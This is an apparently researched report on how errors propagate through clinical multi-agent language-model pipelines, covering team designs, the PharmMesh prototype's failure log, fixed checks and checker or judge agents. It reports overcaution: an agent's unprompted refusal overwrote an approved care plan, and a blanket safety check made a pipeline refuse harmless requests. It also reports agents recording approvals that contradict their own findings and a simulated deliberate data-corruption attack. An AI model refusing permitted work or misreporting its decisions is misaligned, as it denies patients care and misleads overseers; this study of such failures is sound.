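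The two studies are compatible because their agents divided work differently. Klang's worker agents did separate jobs and did not use each other's answers, so one agent's wrong dose did not cause errors in the others' work. The Stanford agents shared one job, and each depended on the one before. A hospital can expect to gain from keeping unrelated records out of the same prompt, but whether it gains from dividing the work on one record depends on the task. On diagnosis, the Stanford teams beat single agents in only 53% of comparisons.

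Dividing one job into parts can work. *TimeTox* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads trial protocols and counts the days a participant would give up for visits and treatment. On 20 synthetic schedules, a single model call overcounted by a median of 2 days for the first month and 11.5 days for a full year, because small counting mistakes built up. A two-stage version, which extracted the structure of the schedule and then calculated from it, was always within three days of the right answer. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, which used written case descriptions, dividing the work among agents reliably helped only when their prompts contained clinical guidelines.

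### How the team is organised

A review cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* found sequential pipelines in 45% of clinical multi-agent studies, designs with a supervisor in 36%, and voting among agents in 9%.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared ways of organising a team on general tasks such as financial analysis, web research and programming. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checks and combines the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The third column of the table is calculated from the success rates.

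| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text agents exchanged and produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, this amplification measure by itself had no significant relationship with success.

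The type of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. Centralised teams raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because several agents could study different sources at once. In a crafting game where each move depends on the last, success fell from 57% for one agent to 28% for centralised teams and 17% for independent ones. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. A hospital willing to spend more on computing might see a smaller drop. The tests used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

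Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested a plain sequential pipeline, which was not among Kim's designs, and five other structures, namely voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. They planted false facts in general-knowledge questions and ran the teams on three Qwen models. A false fact in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

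In a clinical pipeline, the shared input is usually the chart. If the chart lists the father's embolism as the knee patient's own, all five agents in a vote or debate start from the same mistake. Good accuracy on clean input did little to protect against errors in the shared input. With the oldest Qwen model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the shared input was wrong, while the feedback design's fell only from 34% to 28%.

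Yu and colleagues also built a more realistic version of the multiplication model. They measured how each agent changes an error it receives, then combined these measurements along the paths between agents. The predictions of how strongly an error would affect each system had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. When the researchers disabled one agent, their method found it 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most found it only 43% of the time, because the damage may appear further down the chain.

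*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors as infections. An error spreads at first if β × ρ(A) > δ, where β is how readily an agent adopts another's error, δ is how readily an agent drops one, and ρ(A) measures how densely messages connect the agents (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections). In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues found the centralised design best at containing errors. Both results can hold, because an orchestrator can stop a mistake if it checks its workers' output, but can pass the mistake to every agent if it accepts it.

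### When outputs come back as inputs

In a chain that runs only one way, ρ(A) is zero, so an error can pass down the chain but can't keep growing. It can keep growing once an agent's output returns to an earlier step. For example, a documentation agent may write a note, and a coding agent may take a mistaken diagnosis from it. At the next visit, the documentation agent may find that diagnosis in the chart and repeat it, so the chart appears to contain several sources for what was one mistake.

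Suppose a coding agent overstates the severity of patients' illnesses by 2%. Without a loop, the overstatement stays at 2%. If each round starts from the previous round's codes and adds another 2%, the overstatement reaches 22% after ten rounds, and no single round looks unusual.

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates loops like this in a primary-care practice. Five tools, with error rates based partly on published studies, handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals for 1,000 synthetic patients. The paper argues that people class such tools as low-risk because people assess each tool separately.

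A follow-up, *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), compares accidental errors with deliberate corruption of the data in the same simulated practice. A small distortion that persisted through many rounds of feedback produced more than nine times the total error of accidental drift. A single larger distortion without feedback produced only about a quarter more error than accidental drift and was hard to tell from noise. The difference is partly due to the set-up, since the small distortion acted many times and the large one only once.

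Both are simulations, so their results depend on the assumed strength of the feedback. A clinic could measure how often real agents rely on one another's earlier output if its record system marked which entries an agent had written.

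## Failures at handoffs and the fixed checks that catch them

To prevent errors in a chain of agents, a developer has to know where they enter, which error rates don't show. PharmMesh is a prototype in which six agents review a patient's medicines and draft a care plan for a pharmacist. Its developer kept an unusually detailed log of the failures that appeared in February and March 2026 and tried to block each one, usually with a fixed check.

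The first agent organises the patient's data, the second retrieves drug labels and guidelines, and a reasoning agent writes the plan. An audit agent then reviews the plan's wording and sources, and a challenger agent looks for clinical objections. The sixth agent is an orchestrator. Ordinary code sets a red, yellow or green light for the pharmacist, based mainly on whether the challenger agreed with the plan. The agents run on models from several companies, whose names the developer withheld.

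The log has 31 entries, 21 of them marked closed. Sixteen of the closed entries led to a fixed check that runs with the pipeline. The developer resolved three others by repairing existing code or improving the document search, and attributed the last two to flaws in the test cases. All the evidence comes from 81 runs on four invented patients, so it can show how such a pipeline fails but not how often one would fail in a hospital.

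### Agents working from different facts

In one failure, the code that summarised a patient's chart for the challenger did not recognise the category for social history, so the challenger saw "N/A" where the reasoning agent had real entries. No language model had made a mistake, but without the social history a challenger can't object to a plan that overlooks, for example, a patient's heavy drinking. The developer corrected the summary code.

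Agents also calculated a patient's age from the date of birth and got 85 in one run and 86 in another. A one-year error can matter at a cutoff, such as age 80, which doctors use to help choose an apixaban dose for atrial fibrillation. The developer had already written code to calculate ages, but no agent was using its output. Once the developer connected the code to the agents, the age was the same in every run.

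In three runs, the reasoning agent described the age of one set of lab results as "76 days", "11 weeks" and "approximately 11 weeks". These agree, since 76 days is 10.9 weeks, but a program comparing them as text would find three different values. Code now calculates the age from the timestamps and puts each result in one of four classes, from current (up to 48 hours old) to profoundly stale (over 30 days). Every agent receives the same notice.

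An omission took longer to correct. The reasoning agent left one of a patient's ten drugs out of the plan, and the resulting revision passed through four later agents, so the run took 41 minutes instead of the usual 11 to 13. Code now lists the drugs in the chart and the tests each one requires before the reasoning agent starts, and the agent has to address every drug. The developer reports that the plans have since covered all the drugs on the first attempt.

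### Misread messages

Agents mostly write prose, so ordinary code called a parser has to turn it into values the next step can use. The challenger in PharmMesh ticks a box for agreement or dissent and then explains its choice. An early parser searched the whole text for "dissent", found the word in an explanation and recorded an agreement as a dissent. Another program counted the audit finding "No parametric leakage" as a violation because it contained the word "leakage". The developer made the first parser read only the ticked box and added a filter for the second problem.

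In another failure, the orchestrator did not use the type of conflict the challenger had reported and instead created its own label from a yes-or-no safety flag. Four runs of one case produced three different labels. Code now copies the challenger's category into the record.

Both parser errors happened to make the system more cautious, since a dissent turns the light red. One of the repairs makes it less cautious. Sometimes the parsed report contained both an agreement and a safety stop, which should be impossible. The repair deletes the safety stop, which leaves a green light unless another rule raises it. The developer treats the contradiction as a parsing error, but code can't distinguish a misread report from a real warning that the challenger expressed badly. If the repair turned the light red instead, a false warning would take up a few minutes of the pharmacist's time.

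### A refusal in place of the care plan

The most destructive failure began when a parser added harmless technical messages to the audit agent's list of clinical violations. The pipeline then sent an approved plan back for revision, although there was nothing to revise. The reasoning agent replied with a 4,821-character refusal, which the pipeline saved over the 91,479-character plan. In another run, the agent wrote 6,080 characters about the revision request, and this text replaced a 67,000-character plan. The later agents processed the replacement as if it were the plan.

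The developer added a filter that removes technical messages from the list of violations and a rule that cancels a revision if no violations remain. The developer also added code that restores the previous plan if the revised one is less than half as long.

This length check has never fired in the logged runs, so the only evidence that it works comes from reading the code. It would also pass a revision that kept 95% of the text but dropped one drug. The developer credits the filter with saving an approved plan of 91,479 characters, but that is exactly the length of the lost plan, so this success may be a replay of the original failure.

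### When a good plan removes the warning

The sickest of the invented patients in the test set is an 82-year-old man with heart failure who takes digoxin. He has nausea, confusion, a slow pulse and yellow-tinted vision. His potassium is low and his digoxin level is 2.1 nanograms per millilitre, above the threshold of 2.0 at which poisoning is likely. In the run that the developer published in full, the reasoning agent identified the poisoning and wrote a sound plan. The challenger agreed, and the code converted its agreement into a green light, the lowest urgency.

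The challenger agreed in 6 of 16 runs of this case (38%). It was judging the plan, but the light was meant to be about the patient. The developer argues that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because a better plan gives the challenger less to dispute. The light was green for this reason for another patient, an 86-year-old on warfarin and digoxin with very old lab results. Two patients are little evidence of a general trend, but the argument applies to any pipeline that uses disagreement between agents as a warning sign.

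PharmMesh now sets a minimum urgency for warfarin and digoxin, whose harmful doses are close to their effective ones. If a patient takes either drug and has a dangerous blood level, an interacting drug or a symptom of poisoning, the light must be at least yellow. If the patient has both a dangerous level and symptoms, it must be red. The agents can raise the urgency above this minimum but not lower it.

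This drug check is one of 11, out of the pipeline's 29, that read the patient's data rather than the agents' conclusions. The developer considers those 11 immune to agents' errors. But the drug check runs after the first agent has organised the data. If it reads that agent's version of the chart, it would fail whenever the agent left out digoxin.

Fixed rules can't yet replace the challenger. When the developer recalculated the light without the challenger, two of the four patients got a less urgent result. One of them, who had 24-day-old lab results and was waiting for a dose increase, got a green light from the rules alone but a red one from the full pipeline. The log still lists both problems as open.

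### Kinds of fixed check

Most of these repairs have equivalents in other clinical pipelines:

| Kind of check | What the code does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and range | Requires certain fields, units and plausible values | A wrong value that is plausible |
| Calculation | Works out ages and intervals from dates | A wrong date in the chart |
| Completeness | Confirms that the plan covers every listed drug | A drug missing from the list, or bad advice about one on it |
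| Comparison with the source | Looks up quotations and figures in the original | A real quotation that does not support the claim |
| Protection of earlier content | Restores the old version if a revision is far shorter | A small but harmful deletion |
| Minimum urgency | Raises the priority for listed drugs or symptoms | Anything not on the list |
| Caution about unknowns | Treats an unrecognised value as urgent | A familiar value that is wrong |

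Misquotation accounted for 303 of the 747 violations that PharmMesh's audit agent found across 55 runs. The developer therefore added code that looks up each quotation in the retrieved documents. If a quotation joins two passages with an ellipsis, the code cuts it back to its last complete sentence. If the wording isn't exact but at least 70% of the words overlap with the source, the code removes the quotation marks and leaves the sentence as a paraphrase. On the four test cases, it checked 117 quotations, passed 74, corrected 29 and found 14 that named the wrong source. It found no invented quotations.

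The 70% rule can let dangerous errors through. If an agent drops the word "not" from a ten-word warning, nine of the ten words still match, so the code would remove the quotation marks and keep the reversed advice. When the check finds an invented quotation, it only passes a note to the audit agent and doesn't block the plan. The check also has to run again after every revision, because the reasoning agent can introduce new misquotations after earlier ones are corrected. In the digoxin case, it introduced five while revising the plan for other reasons.

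Code can also compare figures. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that estimate why an insurer might refuse a claim. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b and worked on synthetic claims. An orchestrator chooses which agents to call, and a separate gate confirms that it has completed every required step before the report goes out. When the researchers compared the numbers in the reports with the output of the agents' tools, 98% matched. A number can match and still be wrong in context, for example if the report attaches one risk factor's percentage to another. Code also removed all 280 sensitive identifiers that the researchers had found, but that count excludes any they missed.

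Some checks depend on time. *Beyond Component Testing* describes a hypothetical patient with a new symptom after an operation. In this case, medication data must be no more than 60 minutes old when an agent uses it for advice. Without this limit, a chart could pass every other test and still list a drug that a doctor stopped an hour ago. A monitor also escalates the case if the handoff to staff takes too long.

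Other checks act before any agent writes a reply. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a pipeline for discharged patients in which fixed rules send messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts straight to a clinician, whatever the language model concludes. Any rule that has to recognise symptoms in free text probably depends on how the patient phrases the message, although according to the paper these rules do not. Keyword rules found only 6% of the hazards in the Medicaid messages. The knee patient's swollen calf is also not among the paper's four examples.

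A developer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) sets out a strict rule for a pipeline that answers questions from a database. Each of K fixed checks gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the results multiply:

G = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_K

If any fixed check fails, G is 0. The pipeline accepts an answer only if G is 1 and a separate checking agent, running on another company's model, also accepts it. If a fixed check fails or the checking agent asks for a repair, the first agent gets one more attempt. If that also fails, the pipeline gives no answer. In a hospital, someone would then have to take over the case, so stricter checks mean more work for people. The paper's guarantee covers only properties that code can test correctly, which excludes whether the first agent understood the question.

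### How the checks themselves fail

A fixed check catches only the failures its author anticipated. Of the failures in PharmMesh's closed entries, the developer predicted one from the design and discovered the rest by running the pipeline or diagnosing its output. The minimum-urgency list still contains only two drugs, and the knee patient's apixaban is not one of them. Opioids and sedatives such as benzodiazepines are still to be added.

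Developers can try to list failures in advance. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an engineering method to do this for clinical text written by language models. A team works out how each part could fail, what harm would follow and which failures are most critical. This would probably have identified the missing drugs as a possible failure, but perhaps not the technical messages that led to the refusal.

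Writing a check also doesn't guarantee that it runs. The code for calculating ages existed for some time before any agent used it. The developer also accidentally removed a check for a dangerous interaction between warfarin and a common antibiotic while reorganising the code. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a pipeline for reviewing medical studies whose documentation specifies a file format at every handoff, but no code yet rejects files in the wrong format.

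The rule that treats unknown values as urgent may have the same problem. In the published run of the digoxin case, the challenger's category was unclassified. According to the developer's notes, this alone would have forced a red light, but the step-by-step record shows green until the digoxin rule took effect.

Checks can also cause errors. PharmMesh detects symptoms by matching word fragments such as "vomit", so a chart that reads "denies vomiting" would count as a symptom. This false alarm would do little harm, because a symptom alone raises the light only to yellow. *MDIA* (2026) describes added safety steps that made a medical question-answering pipeline worse. A new safety reviewer's output replaced the evidence file that later agents needed. A compulsory drug-safety lookup took up effort that the orchestrator would have put into gathering evidence. Applying a safety check to every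 type of task lowered the score by 13.8 percentage points on 50 test questions, because the pipeline began refusing harmless educational requests.

Even a check that runs reliably can have an unclear rule. PharmMesh's documentation defines the red rule for digoxin in two ways. The step-by-step algorithm requires only a dangerous digoxin level and symptoms, while a table in the same document also requires an interacting drug. A poisoned patient who takes no interacting drug would get a red light under the algorithm but might get only yellow under the table. The tests can't show which version the code follows, because the one test patient with digoxin poisoning also takes interacting drugs.

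Testing checks on the cases that inspired them doesn't show whether they work on other cases. All four invented patients now pass every safety test, but the developer wrote the checks to fix failures in those four cases. The invented charts don't show whether a patient is still taking a drug, so the completeness check has never had to separate current prescriptions from ones that ended years ago, as it would with real charts. The developer also closed an entry about phrases such as "3 days ago" on the grounds that real structured records do not contain them, but such records often include clinicians' notes, where these phrases are common. Testing on real records is possible. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) evaluated a medication-review system on records from Britain's health service.

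For simple rules, mathematical proof can replace some of this testing. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) argues that a pass rate on sample cases does not guarantee correct results on other inputs, and provides 832 sets of clinical rules and processes with safety properties to verify. A proof could show that no combination of levels, symptoms and drugs leaves a patient with digoxin poisoning at green, but not that 2.0 is the right threshold. With that threshold, a man with the same symptoms and a level of 1.9 would be guaranteed only a yellow light, even though, according to PharmMesh's documentation, patients with low potassium can be poisoned at lower levels.

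### Criteria unmet, approval recorded

An agent can also reason correctly and then record a decision that contradicts its reasoning. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, found this in a test using 11 prior authorisation appeals, each against an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. The system could overturn the refusal in full or in part, uphold it, or send it back because the insurer's notice was defective. Two baseline systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with prompts that included the insurer's criteria and stated that upholding a refusal was correct when the evidence supported it.

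One patient had tried only one drug, and not for long enough, so the insurer's refusal to pay for treatment was justified. The first baseline, which made its decision in a single call to the model, found that the patient did not meet the criteria but overturned the refusal. The second baseline wrote a plan first. In an analysis of about 19,000 characters, it correctly found the criteria unmet and set out which findings should lead to which decision. In the next call, the same model overturned the refusal. An auditor who read the analysis would find it correct, but the insurer would act on the decision and pay for the treatment.

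Seck attributes this to a bias towards approval that takes effect when the model commits to a decision. The pattern is consistent, but the test is very small. Upholding the refusal was correct in three cases, and the baselines got all three wrong. Of their six answers in these cases, five overturned the refusal and one sent it back.

Seck's alternative, Cognitive Core, divides the work into steps with fixed output formats, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and reaching a decision. After the system drafts a determination, ordinary code forces a step that challenges it. In these appeals, the decision step must choose one of the four outcomes and can't ask for human review instead. A separate step then sets the level of review for the rest of the case, which can be none, a 10% sample, approval by a person or a complete hold. Cognitive Core also links the entries in its record cryptographically,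 so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This protects the record from tampering, but it also preserves mistaken entries.

The paper reports scores of 10 out of 11 for Cognitive Core and 6 and 5 for the baselines, but its case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. By that count, Cognitive Core made two errors, both of which went to a person before taking effect. The baselines made six and seven errors, all of them silent.

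That comparison favours Cognitive Core, because the baselines had no way to request a review. Cognitive Core also sent seven of the 11 cases to a person, and a random choice of seven would have included both errors 38% of the time. One of the errors arose from its own challenge step, which rejected a correct decision to approve surgery at one of two levels of a patient's neck. Cognitive Core then approved both levels.

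A more direct safeguard is to have ordinary code derive the decision from the findings. *Advancing Healthcare Automation* (Pandey, Amod and Shivang, 2024) comes close to this. It breaks an insurer's criteria into a checklist, and agents judge each item as met, unmet or lacking evidence. The items combine through AND, OR and NOT. For example, Medicare's rule for therapeutic footwear requires diabetes AND at least one of several foot problems, such as a previous ulcer. GPT-4, since replaced, judged 86.2% of individual items and 95.6% of whole checklists correctly. Accuracy can be higher for whole checklists because a mistake about one foot problem doesn't change the result if the patient has another.

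Pandey and colleagues used another agent to combine the items, but a few lines of code could do this and would never record an approval when a required item was unmet. The code would also need to include exceptions to the checklist. In one of Seck's cases, California law overrode the insurer's criteria because physiotherapy would have been unsafe for the patient. Code that applied only the checklist would have upheld the refusal.

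## Agents that check other agents

Many pipelines add checking agents to catch errors that fixed checks miss. Whether this lowers the error rate depends on how often the checking agent makes the same mistake as the agent it checks and how often it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Four designs

Suppose the extraction agent has recorded the father's embolism as the knee patient's own. Developers commonly use one of four designs to catch such errors:

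| Design | What the checking agents read | What they may change |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | One agent's output, sometimes with the discharge note | Nothing directly. They object, and the first agent revises the record or the pipeline blocks it |
| Majority vote | The note, but not one another's answers | Each gives its own answer, and code keeps the most common one |
| Debate | The note and one another's answers and reasons | Their own answers, over several rounds, until they agree or a lead agent decides |
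| Scoring judge | The output and a list of criteria, sometimes with the note | Nothing directly. Code uses the score to accept, reject or rank the output |

PharmMesh's challenger is a critic, and the seven models that read ECG reports voted. A critic or judge that reads only the finished record would have no basis for rejecting a well-formed entry for a past embolism.

Some components act as judges without being called judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of safety filters, agents that route messages, and programs that choose which documents another agent will read. None of the 49 studies it reviewed had audited such components as judges.

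### When two agents make the same mistake

Suppose two agents each give the wrong yes-or-no label with probability e, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one agent's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. If r is 1, both are wrong on exactly the same records. The probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

If each agent is wrong on 10% of records, both are wrong on 1% of records when r is 0 and on 5.5% when r is 0.5. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so a pipeline that accepts any answer the agents agree on will accept all of these errors. The table applies the formula to 10,000 records.

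| Correlation | Both wrong | Agents disagree | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 451 | 1,098 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 550 | 900 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 10.0% |

As the correlation between the agents' errors rises, the agents disagree less often, so the pipeline appears more reliable while more errors get through. When errors are rare, the probability that both agents are wrong is close to the error rate of one agent multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, the second agent would share about four in ten of the first one's errors at any low error rate.

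The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separately judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

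For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main test set, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other test sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

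Kohli's figures probably overstate the problem of shared errors for simple clinical fields. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" are matters of interpretation. But models also share mistakes on questions with fixed answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

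Using better models may not stop a checking agent from making the same mistakes as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. A more accurate pair of agents would make fewer mistakes, but might share a larger proportion of them.

Li and colleagues calculate how correlated errors affect a majority vote among three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 6.1% of the time. (The review gives 5.7%, which leaves out the cases where all three are wrong.) With a correlation of 0.6, the majority would be wrong 11.4% of the time, so tripling the computation would remove only about a quarter of the errors. The 0.6 is an assumption for judges from one model family, based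 on how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which is not the same as a correlation.

### What a checker can spoil

A checker can also do damage by itself. If it fixes a share c of the errors it receives and spoils a share f of the correct items, the new error rate is:

e′ = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 records, of which 2% are wrong. It fixes 60% of the errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct records. It therefore fixes 120 of the 200 wrong records and makes 98 of the 9,800 correct ones wrong, which leaves 178 errors. Checking every record has reduced the error rate only from 2% to about 1.8%. If the agent introduced errors into more than about 1.2% of the correct records, it would increase the total number of errors.

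The same checker is far more useful on poor data. It cuts the error rate to 4.9% if 10% of the records are wrong, but raises it to 1.2% if only 0.5% are wrong. A hospital that improves its extraction agent may therefore have to restrict or remove a checker that used to help.

Agents can change far more than 1% of correct answers to wrong ones. In the handoff tests by Gong and colleagues, agents that read another agent's message abandoned 11% of the answers they had got right alone. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was correct in one note and wrong in the other. The models read each note separately. Thirteen of them got both notes in a pair right less often than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each note.

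Many models flagged both notes in a pair, or neither. They often cited the sentence that contained the error, but also marked the corrected version of that sentence wrong. Ordinary scores don't reveal this problem. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong notes, a program that flagged every note would have an F1 of 0.67 without getting a single pair right. The models were small to medium-sized (up to 70 billion parameters) and had no worked examples in their prompts, so the strongest current models may do much better.

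### Six medical teams under audit

Debate also risks false consensus. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens, and its 2026 version covers 14,400 cases from six architectures. The cases were multiple-choice questions about medical exams, research abstracts and medical images, not record processing, so the rates could be quite different in a data pipeline.

In most of the architectures, several agents analyse the question and a lead agent combines their findings. ReConcile instead takes a vote weighted by each agent's stated confidence. In HealthcareAgent, one agent drafts an answer and three reviewers check it for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. The researchers ran each architecture on several models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and used the same model for every role within a run.

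A separate auditor agent, which also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, read the exchanges step by step and looked for ten kinds of failure. It did not intervene. Three of its findings bear directly on false consensus:

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views without adding or correcting anything | 98.42% |
| Authority bias: an agent's role, or a long and technical answer, outweighed the facts | 28.76% |
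| A wrong majority suppressed a correct minority | 5.11% |

Repetition isn't always harmful, since agents that all start with the right answer may have nothing to add. But it means that the discussion rarely provides the independent second look its designers wanted. The 5.11% is a share of all audited cases, including those where no agent dissented, so the share must be higher among cases in which a minority had the right answer.

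Clinical experts checked the auditor on 400 steps, half of which it had flagged. Its F1 was 0.845 against the majority view of three experts. It missed 6 failures and raised 48 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Even if a quarter of the repetition flags were false, about three cases in four would still show repetition.

The F1 would probably be lower for rare failures, because the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps. If the auditor flagged a failure in 5% of steps and made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, it would find fewer than 60% of the true cases, because it would miss a failure in 3% of the remaining steps.

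Discussion among the agents did little to improve accuracy. In the combined published results, a single model answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, while the six team architectures scored between 70.2% and 74.3% on the same questions with the same models. HealthcareAgent, the design with three safety reviewers, scored lowest. The reviewers did not make its answers more accurate, but the result doesn't show that they made its advice less safe, because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether warnings are useful.

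An earlier version of the study, which used 3,600 cases and different models, gave different figures, partly because it counted different things. For example, it reported that a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the architecture. These percentages are close to the teams' overall error rates, so they probably include many cases in which no agent had the right answer.

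The earlier version reports that discussion turned a wrong majority into a right answer in 0.4% to 2.3% of cases, and a right majority into a wrong answer in 0.2% to 3.0%. In the checker formula, this means discussion fixed between 1% and 8% of wrong initial majorities and spoiled between 0.3% and 4.5% of right ones. HealthcareAgent fixed the smallest share and spoiled the largest.

### Judges and the experts they replace

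Scoring judges are attractive because experts are slow and expensive, but a hospital that relies on a judge needs evidence that its scores match those of experts. In a review of 49 healthcare studies up to January 2026, Li and colleagues found that this evidence is often limited. Thirteen studies used no human validators, and the other 36 used a median of three. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first.

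The choice of models makes the lack of validation more serious. Twenty-seven studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. If a GPT judge scores text that another GPT model wrote, both may lack the same medical knowledge, in which case the judge will approve the error. Li and colleagues call this "shared ignorance". Comparing the judge's scores with the first model's confidence would not reveal the error, because both would be high.

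Agreement between judges and experts was fairly high on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93) but lower on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71), where experts also disagree with each other. In one benchmark, agreement was 0.47 between judges and clinicians and 0.43 among clinicians. No study tested whether judges took account of the individual patient's history, so a judge could approve a clear, well-written instruction to take ibuprofen even though the knee patient is on apixaban, which makes bleeding more likely.

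Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared single judges with panels on 40 summaries of real patients' records. Physicians had scored each summary on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. The best single judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best panel reached 0.768. All its agents were o3-mini, with one told to score generously, another told to score harshly and an orchestrator to settle the result.

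The panel overrated the organisation of one summary. The physicians' median score was 3 out of 5. The single judge also gave it a 3, because one event was out of order. In the panel, the agent told to be generous gave it a 5. The agent told to be harsh did not look at the dates any more closely and also gave it a 5. The orchestrator adopted that score because the two agents agreed.

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because its score was the median of seven runs and the panel ran only once. The margins of error also overlap. The correlation measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with the physicians' scores, so it doesn't penalise a judge that consistently scores too high. The single judge usually matched the physicians or scored one point higher, while the panel's errors were more evenly split between too high and too low. The study therefore shows that the panel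 did not beat one judge, but it doesn't show that panels are worse in general. The single judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took ten minutes.

### What makes a checker useful

The evidence that checking agents work is much stronger when they can read the source. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested such checkers on runs by agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

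In the table, discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that they flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

| What the judge reads | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
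| Also the data the record system returned | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Judges that read only the final answer were useless, even though they flagged more than half of all runs. Giving judges the data from the record system helped most, especially when an agent had misreported a value, because they could compare it with the original. Adding the agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to catch. Ghafouri does not establish why, but plausible reasoning may distract a judge from the number.

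Fixed checks and judges caught different errors:

| Planted error | Fixed checks | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped blood test | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Changed unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%, which is good evidence for combining the two. But the study can't show how many false alarms the fixed checks would cause, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly for passing those checks.

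Majority voting made misreported values, the hardest errors to catch, even harder to catch. Individual judges flagged 49% of them on average, but the majority flagged only 35%. When most judges miss an error, the vote overrides the few that flagged it. In 9 of 40 verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge wrote that the reported value conflicted with the record but still called the run safe. Medical training didn't guarantee better checking, as MedGemma 27B missed four of nine tenfold overdoses and no other judge missed any.

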